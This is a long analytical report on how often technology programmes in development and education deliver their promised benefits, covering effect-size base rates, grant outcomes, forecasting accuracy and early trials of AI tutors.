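By the end of 2015 about 3.2 billion people were using the internet, more than three times as many as in 2005. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* (2016) concluded that the overall effect of this spread on economic growth, jobs and public services "has fallen short and is unevenly distributed". Well-educated, well-connected people had received most of the benefits. The Bank itself had invested $12.6 billion in information and communication technology over the previous decade, according to a press release, *Digital Technologies* (2016).

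The Bank's first reason was that nearly 60% of people were still offline. Its second was that new risks cancelled out some of the benefits. A few firms could come to dominate a market, automation could widen inequality, and governments could use the technology to control citizens. The Bank argued that opportunities may turn into these risks where the rules, skills and institutions that complement technology are weak. An online shop can't lower prices if regulations keep new firms out of the market. Software makes an office worker more productive only if she can use it. A digital register can show whether a teacher came to school, but how well he teaches still depends on his training and motivation. In Tanzania, the organisers of one project asked villagers to report broken water points by text message. They hoped for 3,000 messages but received 53 in six months, and the project closed.

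The overall verdict rests mostly on a comparison of trends. World productivity growth slowed while the internet spread, but a financial crisis struck midway through that period, and growth might have been slower still without the internet. The Bank acknowledged that economists find it very hard to trace growth to a single technology, and that free services have benefits that national accounts miss. Its account of complements has better support, since the studies of village electricity, microcredit and school laptops are all consistent with it. Ten years later, the Bank's economists attached similar conditions to their forecasts for AI.

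### Does technology only amplify?

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's laboratory in India, goes further than the Bank. In *Geek Heresy* (2015), he argues that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions that people and institutions already have. Computers make a good school better but do nothing for a school whose teachers don't turn up, and a corrupt ministry may use them to find new ways to steal. Giving everyone the same device will therefore usually widen the gap between rich and poor, because the rich can do more with it.

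Several of the results above fit this thesis well. Microcredit most helped people who already had a business, and electricity most helped villages that were already large. These are fair tests because the researchers could measure business experience and population before the technology arrived. In other cases the thesis is too easy to defend, because whenever a project succeeds, one can say afterwards that the capacity must have been there.

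Mobile money is harder to explain as amplification. Toyama can point out that M-Pesa amplified what Kenya already had: people sent money to relatives, one trusted company had most of the country's phone customers, and the central bank let that company experiment. But M-Pesa failed in South Africa, which was richer and had stronger banks. The operator had hoped for 10 million users there but closed the service in 2016 with about 76,000 active users. Most South African adults already had bank accounts and did not need another way to pay. M-Pesa did more in Kenya because the existing institutions were weaker, whereas a simple multiplier would predict a larger effect where institutions were stronger.

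The crop varieties also fit Toyama's argument only in part. As he would expect, farmers with irrigation, fertiliser and roads gained first and most. Sub-Saharan Africa, which lacked many of these, gained much less in the early decades. But breeders had also concentrated on wheat and rice for Asia and Latin America, and produced few varieties suited to African crops and conditions until the 1980s. The technology itself was therefore much of the reason for Africa's small early gains. Seeds are also easier to use than a telecentre, because the breeder has done the difficult work in advance and farmers already know how to plant.

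A better rule than Toyama's would therefore consider both whether people have what they need to use a technology and how badly served they are without it. Kenya's phone users had what they needed to use phones and were badly served without them. Villagers who swapped a handpump for a PlayPump had little need for the new pump and could not repair it.

| Technology | Promise | Result | Time taken |
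|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit | Poor people would build businesses and escape poverty | Profits up by about 7%, possibly zero | Measured after 14 to 40 months |
| Improved cookstoves | Clean stoves and fuels in 100 million homes by 2020; better health | In Orissa, slightly less smoke at first; no health gain | Smoke benefit gone after 1 year |
| PlayPumps | Clean water for up to 10 million people by 2010 | About a third of the planned pumps installed; many idle or replaced | Promoter gave up its stock after 3 years |
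| Electricity for rural homes | Every Kenyan household connected by 2020; development would follow | Little economic change, except in large Indian villages | Measured after up to 5 years; decades in Brazil |
| Telecentres | One in every Indian village by 2007 | Target missed; many closed; effect on income unknown | A few years before closure |
| Blockchain in aid | Cheaper payments, honest records | No evidence of the claimed results in 43 projects | None shown by 2018 |
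| High-yield crops | Enough food for three decades | Yields up 44%; large but less certain income gains | About 20 years of breeding, then 45 years of spread |
| Mobile phones in Kerala | No formal promise | Fishermen's profits up about 8%, prices down about 4% | Months |
| Undersea internet cables | Growth and jobs | Employment gains that a reanalysis could not confirm | A few years |
| Mobile money in Kenya | Easier loan repayments | Families better protected against shocks; perhaps 2% of households out of poverty | 4 years to reach most homes, 7 to the poverty estimate |

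## How often new programmes work and how large the gains are

The PlayPump and high-yield rice show how badly or how well a technology can turn out, but not how often either happens. Measuring that requires collecting every result from a defined group of programmes, including the unremarkable ones. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for schools. Their counts cover reading schemes, teacher training, tutoring and much else as well as software, so they show how new ideas in education fare generally.

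### Two funders that publish every result

Journals prefer striking results, so reviews of published research tend to overstate how well programmes work. Education researcher John Hattie's well-known synthesis put the average effect of educational programmes at 0.40 standard deviations. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) avoided this problem by using only trials funded by the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, and the evaluation centre of the US Department of Education, which both publish all their results. They had paid for 141 suitable trials, with 1.2 million pupils.

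The average effect across the trials was 0.06 SD and the median was 0.03. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* calculates that, with the average effect, a randomly chosen pupil who had the programme would have a 51.7% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen pupil who did not. Effects ranged from −0.16 to 0.74 SD. Pupils who had the programme did significantly better in 23% of the trials and significantly worse in 3%. In the rest, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

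The 23% of trials that came out positive may understate how many programmes work, because most of the trials were too small to detect a gain of the usual size. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated that the average trial would have had only a 23% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.06 SD. So if all 141 programmes had raised scores by that much, about 23% of the trials would still have come out positive. The programmes were probably not equally good, because the results varied more than chance would explain. But the 23% figure alone can't show how many of the other programmes brought a small gain and how many brought none.

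In *Experimental education research*, Sims, Anders and colleagues extended the English data to 2025 and found that newer trials were not appreciably more precise. With the usual margin of error, a middling result can't be told apart from results anywhere between the 10th and 70th percentiles, so rankings of programmes by effect size mean little. Even the simplest kind of trial would need nearly 20,000 pupils to detect a gain of 0.04 SD reliably.

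Both funders had picked these programmes because they looked promising. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest three reasons for the disappointing results: the research behind the programmes was unreliable, good ideas became poor programmes, or the trials were badly suited to detecting real benefits. The third reason explains why so many single trials were inconclusive, but small samples don't lower the average, which is fairly precise across all 141 trials (95% range 0.04 to 0.08 SD). The choice of test could lower it, though. One English trial paid pupils to try harder and then measured their national examination results, which depend on much besides that year's effort.

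### What counts as a large gain

For decades researchers called an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed these thresholds in the 1960s based on a few laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Kraft (2020) collected 747 randomised education trials that used standardised tests, and proposed calling effects below 0.05 SD small, 0.05 to 0.20 medium, and 0.20 or more large.

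He defends the lower thresholds by noting that a year of ordinary schooling barely counts as a large effect even under them. A fifth-grader's scores rise by about 0.40 SD or less in a year, and only around 40% of that rise comes from school. The rest comes from growing older and learning elsewhere. A programme that adds 0.20 SD therefore adds about as much as a year of school does at that age.

Kraft's labels compare programmes with one another, so a "medium" gain may still be too small to justify a programme's price. Kraft cites an estimate that raising achievement by 0.20 SD increases lifetime earnings by about 2%. For someone who would otherwise earn $1 million over a career, that is $20,000, and a gain of 0.05 SD would be worth perhaps $5,000 if the relationship is proportional. Such a gain could easily justify spending $100 per pupil, but it would have to last. In Vadodara, most of the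 gain had disappeared a year after the computer sessions ended.

*How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (Evans and Yuan, 2022) includes 96 randomised trials that measured reading or mathematics in low- and middle-income countries. The median effect was again 0.10 SD, and in both collections the small trials reported much larger gains than the large ones.

| Trials | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
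|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft, all | −0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.47 SD |
| Kraft, up to 100 pupils | −0.10 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.77 SD |
| Kraft, more than 2,000 pupils | −0.06 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.17 SD |
| Evans and Yuan, all | −0.04 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.45 SD |
| Evans and Yuan, up to 732 pupils | −0.04 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.56 SD |
| Evans and Yuan, more than 4,974 pupils | −0.01 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.24 SD |

Selective publication probably explains part of the gap in effect sizes between small and large trials. Small trials produce more extreme results by chance, and if researchers leave the poor ones unpublished, the published results overstate the gains. Evans and Yuan tested for this by comparing journal articles with working papers and reports. The median effect was 0.09 SD in journal articles and 0.11 SD in the other group, so journals were not favouring larger effects. The test is only partial because it misses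 results that nobody wrote up.

The rest of the gap is presumably real. It is easier to run a programme well in ten schools than in a thousand, and researchers often start with the pupils they expect to benefit most. A government planning a national programme should start from the rows for large trials. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) reports that 36% of the effects in trials with standardised tests fell below 0.05 SD, and that including unpublished failures would raise the share.

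### Does earlier evidence help?

From 2010 to 2016 the US government's Investing in Innovation Fund (i3) gave out 172 grants worth $1.4 billion. Development grants paid for new ideas without requiring evidence that they worked. Validation grants and the larger Scale-up grants went to programmes that had already worked somewhere. Every grantee had to pay for an independent evaluation.

*Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 148 evaluations that were finished in time. It counted a programme as a success if pupils did significantly better on at least one outcome and significantly worse on none.

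| Grant | Evaluations | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 99 | 15 | 15% |
| Validation | 40 | 19 | 48% |
| Scale-up | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| All | 148 | 39 | 26% |

Programmes with earlier evidence succeeded about three times as often as new ideas. The true ratio is probably smaller, because nearly a third of the Development evaluations were not rigorous enough to count and were recorded as non-successes. Without them, the success rate for new ideas would be a little over 20%. The Scale-up rate is based on only nine grants, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 81%. About two-thirds of the Scale-up grantees also left a fairly large number of their schools, teachers or pupils out of the evaluation, often without explaining why.

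Still, about half of the programmes that had worked before did not clearly work again. Poor delivery can't be the whole explanation, since 68% of all grantees delivered their programme adequately and only 26% succeeded. Goodson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the features successful programmes shared, such as their aims or the ages they served.

People still cite an older, less encouraging count. Kraft wrote in 2020 that i3 had chosen 67 programmes because of prior success and that only 12 of them worked at scale. Those totals are correct for the first evaluations to finish, but only the Validation and Scale-up grants were chosen for prior success. Two-thirds of all i3 grants went to new ideas, which makes a low overall success rate much less surprising.

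### Education technology in poorer countries

There is no equally good distribution of results for technology alone, but the Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel's *2023 Cost-Effective Approaches to Improve Global Learning* compares it with other ways to spend a school budget. The report draws on more than 550 evaluations from low- and middle-income countries and rates each approach on its effect, its cost and whether it has worked at scale.

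The panel rated laptops, tablets and computers alone a "Bad Buy", meaning strong, repeated evidence shows that such programmes have often failed or cost too much for what they achieve. It put using mobile phones to support learning under "Promising but Limited Evidence", along with software that adapts to the child's level in schools that already have computers. *Will AI in education succeed?* (Olsen and Thomas, 2026) points out that none of the eight approaches in the top two tiers is an education-technology reform. Those tiers include structured lesson plans with support for teachers, and grouping children by what they know instead of by age.

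Textbooks, school buildings, smaller classes and higher salaries are also Bad Buys when a government provides them alone, so the low rating is not specific to technology. The panel objects to buying things without changing how anyone teaches. In October 2025, the World Bank's *Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel* (2025) still presented the 2023 ratings as current. It describes programmes in the "promising" tier as lacking evidence on cost-effectiveness or examples at scale. The results for Mindspark in Indian state schools, published in 2025, supply some of that missing evidence, so adaptive software may now deserve a better rating.

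Newer reviews are no more enthusiastic about the overall record. VoxDev's review of education technology in developing countries describes "sporadic success". *From Access to Impact* (Curtiss Wyss and Olsen, 2026) draws on 57 publications and interviews with a dozen officials, company staff and others in South and Southeast Asia. It reports little evidence on which products improve learning, and little demand for such evidence from the people who buy them. One company judged its product by usage figures and teachers' own reports, and looked only at the best-performing teachers. The paper also cites an estimate that the total cost of owning a technology, including repairs, replacements, subscriptions and training, can be three to seven times its initial price.

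Few studies follow a programme for long enough to see whether it survives those bills. Brookings' *How to avoid past edtech pitfalls as we begin using AI* gives a "back-of-the-envelope" judgement that scaling education technology in these countries has had little sustained impact. The paper gives no percentage or working for this judgement, so it is an informed opinion rather than a base rate.

### Tutoring, from two standard deviations to a tenth of that

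Tutoring shows especially clearly how gains shrink as programmes grow, because researchers have tested it at every size. Khan also used tutoring as the benchmark when he introduced his AI tutor.

Bloom's figure of two standard deviations (SD) came from small experiments by his doctoral students at the University of Chicago. Children in grades 4, 5 and 8 studied probability or map-making for three or four weeks. One group had ordinary lessons. A second had "mastery" lessons, with frequent tests and individual feedback, and scored 1 SD higher than the first. A third had the tests and feedback as well as a tutor, one-to-one or in a small group, and scored 2 SD higher than the first.

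Children can improve enormously on a probability test when they are new to the subject and the test covers exactly what the tutor taught, but improving their mathematics as a whole is much harder. Kraft notes that Bloom's effects are 8 to 20 times as large as those in several recent trials that tutored children daily for a full school year and used standardised mathematics tests. The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn observed in a 2011 review that Bloom's tutored children also had to score higher before moving on than the children in mastery lessons did, so some of the 2 SD may have come from the stricter standard.

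VanLehn put the effect of human tutors at 0.79 SD, far below Bloom's figure. He found that computer tutors that checked each step of a pupil's work did almost as well, at 0.76 SD. The measured gain again depends heavily on the kind of test. In a 2016 review of 50 evaluations, James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher found that computer tutors raised scores by about 0.73 SD on tests written for the study or the course, but by only 0.13 SD on standardised tests.

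Andre Nickow and two colleagues pooled 96 randomised trials of human tutoring in 2020 and found an average gain of 0.37 SD. This is still one of the largest effects in education, and it helped persuade American school districts to buy tutoring on a large scale after the pandemic. To estimate what those districts should expect, Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken pooled 265 trials in 2024. The average gain was roughly 0.4 SD across all the trials, but only about 0.14 to 0.2 SD in large American programmes with standardised tests. Nashville's school district ran its own programme for thousands of pupils and found gains of about 0.04 to 0.09 SD in reading and none on average in mathematics.

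Some of the loss comes from pupils who never turn up. In one trial of intensive tutoring in Chicago, pupils who took part gained 0.23 SD in mathematics, but the average gain among all pupils offered tutoring was 0.13 SD. Large programmes also have to find many more tutors and fit sessions into timetables not designed for them. The Center for Global Development's *Does Edtech Scale?* distinguishes policies that are hard to get right at scale, because they need skill and changed behaviour, from those that are hard to get wrong. Good tutoring is plainly in the first group. Software delivers the same exercises in every school, which should limit the loss, but somebody still has to get pupils to do them.

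A gain of 0.15 SD from a large tutoring programme is good by the standards of school reform. It looks like a failure only when compared with the 2 SD gain Bloom reported, which no large programme has come near.

### Failure rates for government technology

Reported success rates are much lower outside education. The most quoted estimate comes from Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester, who estimated in 2003 that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50% partial failures and 15% successes. He called a project a total failure if it never came into use or its owners abandoned it at once. A partial failure missed major goals or had serious unwanted effects.

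Heeks based these percentages on about 40 case reports and earlier surveys of particular countries and donors, and he acknowledged that nobody knew the true rates. People often cite them as if he had drawn a random sample. Even a random sample of 40 would leave the success rate anywhere between about 7% and 29%, and people who write up cases do not choose them at random. Some are drawn to disasters, while others want their own projects to look good, so it is unclear whether the percentages are too high or too low.

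The categories also depend on judgement. A tax system that works well but arrives two years late and serves half the planned offices could be classed as a partial failure or a modest success. And the figures are more than twenty years old. They support the claim that government technology projects often miss their goals, but the 15% figure is too unreliable to use in a calculation.

### Why a fund can profit from mostly failures

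New programmes can be a good investment even if most of them fail. Suppose a fund spends $1 million on each of ten projects. If nine achieve nothing and the tenth produces benefits worth $50 million, the fund has still produced $5 of benefits for each dollar it spent.

In 2021 the economist Michael Kremer and three colleagues studied roughly 40 of the earliest grants made by Development Innovation Ventures, a fund within USAID. They estimated the benefits of a handful that had reached many people and had usable data, and counted the benefits of all the others as zero. Even so, the estimated social benefits came to about $17 for every dollar spent on the whole portfolio. One of the successes was a dispenser that lets villagers add chlorine to their water as they collect it.

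The estimate is cautious in that it counts the benefits of the other grants as zero. But a few projects supply all the counted benefits, so a mistake about one of them could change the ratio a lot. Kremer also helped found the fund and develop the chlorine dispenser, so he was judging his own work. Even if he and his colleagues overstated the benefits fivefold, the fund would still have returned more than three dollars per dollar spent.

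Education programmes differ far more in cost and reach than in how much they improve learning. The 90th percentile gain in Kraft's collection is less than five times the median, but one programme may cost $50 per pupil and spread to millions while another costs $4,000 and is never used outside its first district. A portfolio's best results are therefore unlikely to come from enormous learning gains, and can come from a cheap programme with a modest effect.

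The argument works only for a funder that starts small, measures results and expands what succeeds. The i3 fund tried to do this, and 38% of the Development and Validation grantees that improved results went on to win a larger grant. A ministry that buys one untested product for every school in the country cannot rely on the average return across a portfolio, because its result depends on that one product.

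### The base rates

| Question | Base rate | Source | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a new idea show a gain? | 15%, or a little over 20% of those tested rigorously | Goodson and colleagues | US grants only; one good outcome among several is enough |
| How often does an idea that worked before show a gain again? | About half (24 of 49) | Goodson and colleagues | Few cases; some evaluations left out many participants |
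| How often does a large trial detect a gain? | 23% | Lortie-Forgues and Inglis | Most trials would miss a small gain |
| What is the typical gain in a large trial? | 0.03 to 0.06 SD | Lortie-Forgues and Inglis; Kraft; Evans and Yuan | Covers all kinds of programme; says little about how long gains last |
| How large are the best tenth of results in large trials? | At least 0.17 SD in richer countries and 0.24 SD in poorer ones | Kraft; Evans and Yuan | Luck inflates the highest results |

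The results for school software fit these figures reasonably well. The US trial of reading and mathematics products found differences of 0.02 to 0.07 SD on its standardised tests, close to the typical gain. Mindspark's gain of 0.22 SD in mathematics in Indian state schools is near the top tenth for large trials in poorer countries.

The typical gain of 0.03 to 0.06 SD in the table already includes the programmes that did nothing, so it is the expected gain from a programme about which nothing else is known. Multiplying it by the 23% success rate would count failures twice and give about 0.01 SD, which is far too pessimistic. The success rates are for forecasters who first estimate how much a programme would achieve if it worked and then allow for the chance that it won't.

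## How accurate forecasts of benefit have been

To decide how much to discount a promise, a government needs to know what people forecast and what then happened. Promoters of school technology seldom made numerical forecasts, but railway planners, development banks and economists who run trials have recorded thousands, and researchers have compared many of them with the outcomes.

### The planning fallacy

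In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded Israeli education officials that schools should teach decision-making, and he assembled a team to write a textbook. About a year in, the members guessed that they needed about two more years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but by then the education ministry had lost interest.

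Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this error the planning fallacy. People forecast from the details of their own plan and neglect the record of similar plans, even when they know it. The proposed remedy starts with the average for the reference class and moves away from it only as far as past estimates of this kind have deserved:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

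Suppose a ministry expects a programme to raise scores by 0.30 standard deviations (SD), but similar programmes have averaged 0.05 SD. If the correlation between earlier estimates and results (*r*) is 0.4, the corrected estimate is 0.05 + 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.05), or 0.15 SD. If past estimates had no relation to results, the ministry should ignore its own estimate and use 0.05 SD.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies large projects, turned this idea into a procedure for planners, which he described in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The planner collects finished projects of the same type, records how far each one missed its forecast, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. If half of past railways cost at least 40% more than planned, adding 40% to a new railway's budget gives it an even chance of staying within that budget. The British government has adopted such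 corrections. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg widened the term "planning fallacy" to include overestimating benefits as well as underestimating costs and delays. Officials usually call the same tendency *optimism bias*.

### Railways, dams and roads

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, assembled records of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries and divided the actual costs and benefits by those planners had forecast when they decided to build.

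| Project type | Actual cost ÷ forecast | Actual benefit ÷ forecast | Projects with benefit data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 84 |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 | 4 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 74 |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 23 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 23 |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 | 20 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 26 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 532 |
| All, weighted average | 1.39 | 0.94 | 786 |

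(The article's text puts the average cost overrun for dams at 85%, but its table gives 96%.)

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that cost-benefit analysis, as planners practise it, is "worse than worthless", but their benefit figures don't support such a harsh verdict. Planners badly overestimated the use of railways and rapid bus lines, though the bus figure comes from only four projects. Their forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were nearly right on average. Flyvbjerg and Bester also say that planners overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by roughly 50 to 200%, depending on the type of project. Dividing the averages in their table gives only about 30% for roads and less than 50% for three other types.

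The article usually measures benefits by counting use in the first year, such as the number of train passengers, which does not show how much those passengers gained. A bad forecast also does not prove that a project was a mistake. Suppose planners expected a railway to return $3 for every dollar spent. If its benefits were 66% of the forecast and its costs were 140%, the averages for rail, it would still return about $1.41 per dollar (3 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40).

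Estimates from other samples differ. Awojobi and Jenkins (2015), in *Were the hydro dams financed by the World Bank*, found an average real cost overrun of 27% for 58 dams, less than a third of the figure in the table. Outsiders can't easily find out why the figures differ, because Flyvbjerg's dataset is not freely available.

### Returns on development projects

Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals*, criticises Flyvbjerg and Bester for judging projects by construction costs and traffic instead of by their overall return to society. Development banks estimate that return as an *economic rate of return*, a yearly percentage that counts money as well as gains nobody pays for, such as the time travellers save. The World Bank calculates it for many projects before approving them and again after construction.

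Pohl and Mihaljek (1992), in *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice*, compared the annual rates of return estimated at approval and at completion for 1,015 World Bank projects, mostly in farming, transport and energy. The average fell from 22% to 16%, so the forecasts overstated returns by more than a third. Individual forecasts were much worse than the average suggests. The Bank expected one Indian seed project to return 158% a year, and later put the figure at 11%.

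Parra López found no such gap in 574 later transport projects that three development banks reported on between 2000 and 2024. The World Bank's road projects averaged 35.6% before construction and 37.6% after, and its other transport projects 29.9% and 29.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were those for the other two banks' projects. Costs overran and construction typically finished about two years late, but many roads carried more traffic than expected, which made up for it.

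He attributes this accuracy to the way the banks work. The bank, rather than the government that wants the road, makes the final appraisal and has to check the result afterwards. If he is right, optimism bias arises largely because promoters exaggerate when nobody checks their forecasts. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the World Bank was also appraising other people's projects and checking the results when Pohl and Mihaljek found their six-point gap. Their sample also included many farming projects, whose returns depend on crop prices that are hard to foresee.

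In both studies, the banks themselves made the second estimate soon after the project opened, so it still included forecasts of later benefits. The World Bank's own evaluators report that the share of its projects justified by cost-benefit analysis has been falling for decades, partly because benefits are hard to quantify. The older study did not cover the education sector. The most reassuring results therefore come from projects whose benefits are relatively easy to count, such as roads, and the benefits of a chatbot for pupils are much harder to forecast.

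### Predicting the results of trials

Trials give a cleaner test because researchers can collect forecasts before anyone knows the result. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website built to collect such forecasts. Of these, 66 had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the particular field did not help, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

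The average forecast was nevertheless a good guide to which effects would be larger. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis asked 863 academics to forecast the results of seven experiments on policies such as psychotherapy and training. Given two policies, 65% of individuals picked the better one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The average forecast of 30 academics was right 86% of the time. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope report a correlation of 0.77 between the average forecast of 208 experts and the effects of 15 ways of motivating people to work at a dull online task.

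In five studies reported in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022), 640 behavioural scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but they can both be right. If experts predict gains of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 SD from three programmes that produce 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 SD, they have ranked the programmes perfectly, yet a forecast of zero would have been closer every time. A ministry could reasonably use expert opinion to choose between programmes while distrusting it on the size of the gain. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records, a correction much like Kahneman and Tversky's.

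Some of the overestimate may come from how researchers ask the question. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, had people forecast the results of development trials with a slider, and those whose slider covered a wider range gave higher forecasts.

Government officials' forecasts matter more than academics' because officials decide what to buy. Vivalt and Coville (*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, 2023) surveyed 400 officials, aid-agency staff and researchers, mostly at development-bank workshops and headquarters. They asked how much school meals, or cash payments to families who send their children to school, would raise enrolment from 90%. Officials expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in their answers, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

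However, the officials were not clearly wrong, because their guesses were spread much like the results of 36 real studies of cash payments, which averaged a gain of 4.4 percentage points. That average leaves out results below zero or above ten points, which may make the officials look more accurate than they were. It is clearer that each official was too certain.

Vivalt and Coville then showed people new results, and everyone, including researchers, tended to change their minds more after good news than after bad. By the study's estimate, someone who read six typical studies would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points where the evidence justified 4.1, so reading more research would not by itself correct the optimism.

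AI models may be able to help forecast benefits. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics trials whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of the forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell within 0.053 SD of the reported result. When the average result of the other papers was used as the forecast instead, half fell within 0.082 SD. This is impressive, but 0.05 SD is about the whole gain from a typical large education programme. A forecast with that error can help to identify a very good programme, but will often fail to distinguish a modest one from a useless one.

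### Scoring technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list ranged from widespread business use of computers to individual flying platforms. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct and on time. In computing and communications, about 80% were correct.

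A panel can score vague predictions, such as Kahn and Wiener's "some control of weather", but another panel might have scored them differently. Shannon Fye and three colleagues addressed this in 2013 by rating how much interpretation each forecast needed before anyone could score it. Forecasts in government documents needed the most interpretation but came true about as often as others. Experts were best at predicting whether a technology would arrive, while statistical methods were best at predicting when. Technologies were as likely to arrive before the forecast date as after it.

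Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti examined forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. Forecasts about handling information were more accurate than those about physical effects such as armour or explosives. All three studies found that people had forecast computing and information technology relatively well. But most of these forecasts were about what machines would do or whether people would use them. The panel could judge Kahn and Wiener right that businesses would use computers everywhere without asking how much better off this made anyone.

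### Why capability forecasts can be too low and benefit forecasts too high

Recent forecasts of AI capability have often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, and it scored the first results in 2025. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had also given probabilities of about 7 to 20% to the scores that AI went on to reach on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had given those scores probabilities of about 21 to 44%.

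The same surge in language models caused all four misses, so they are not independent. Forecasts over shorter periods have also done better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected predictions for the end of 2025 and scored them in early 2026. The typical forecaster was fairly close on test scores but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Experts have also sometimes been too optimistic about AI instead of too cautious. Those surveyed in 1973 expected a robot tutor as good as a human teacher to be on sale by 1988.

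Forecasts of benefit have been too high more often than too low. The trial forecasts and most of the promises about classroom technology were too high, though there are exceptions, such as the traffic forecasts for the development banks' roads. A forecaster can easily underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate how much it will benefit people, because the benefit also depends on other things.

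Suppose someone predicts that a new AI tutor will raise scores by 0.1 SD among pupils who use it every week, and that half of all pupils will do so. If the other pupils gain nothing, the predicted average gain is 0.05 SD. The tutor actually raises regular users' scores by 0.2 SD, but only one pupil in ten uses it every week, so the average gain is 0.02 SD. The predicted average gain was 2.5 times the actual one, even though the forecast underestimated the effect on regular users by half.

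Part of the contrast may arise because Edison and the makers of the PlayPump had something to sell and the superforecasters did not. Self-interest can't explain all of it, though, because the academics who predicted the results of other people's trials also had nothing to sell and still overestimated the benefits.

Despite the contrast, forecasts of AI's benefits could also be too low. Someone who based a forecast on the AI of 2022 may have assumed that a teacher would have to plan the lessons, choose the exercises and notice which students were stuck. If a later system does some of that work, it will need less help from a teacher than the forecaster assumed, and the benefit could be larger than expected.

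## Trials of AI tutors and teaching assistants

Researchers have begun to measure how much students learn from generative AI and how much teacher support they need when using it. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed 52 studies that could credibly separate AI's effect on education from other causes. Most were randomised trials. The team's previous review, published in March, covered 20 studies.

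In studies, AI sometimes helped students who used it to understand new material and sometimes made no difference. Students who let it do their work often learned less. Most of the studies took place in universities, and no good evidence was found on whether gains last.

Students' opinions were a poor guide to how much they learned. In one trial in England covered by the review, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied passages of text by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, but pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it more helpful.

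### Chatbot lessons in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, the researchers offered places by lottery to first-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, who had asked to take part. Winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs on topics from the English syllabus with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task, but did not teach the lesson. Pupils who lost the lottery got no extra sessions.

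On a test at the end, the winners scored 0.31 SD higher. But this test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which pupils would pick up from six weeks with a chatbot. In English, the main subject of the programme, the gain was 0.23 SD. The winners also scored 0.21 SD higher on their schools' ordinary English exam. This is the most convincing result of the trial, because the schools set that exam independently and it covered much more than the sessions did.

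Only 422 of the 657 winners (64%) and 337 of the 671 losers (50%) took the researchers' final test. If the missing losers were unusually able, the comparison would overstate the programme's effect. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about who was missing, and it remained positive. The result also depends heavily on one large school, which supplied a third of the winners. Without it, the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

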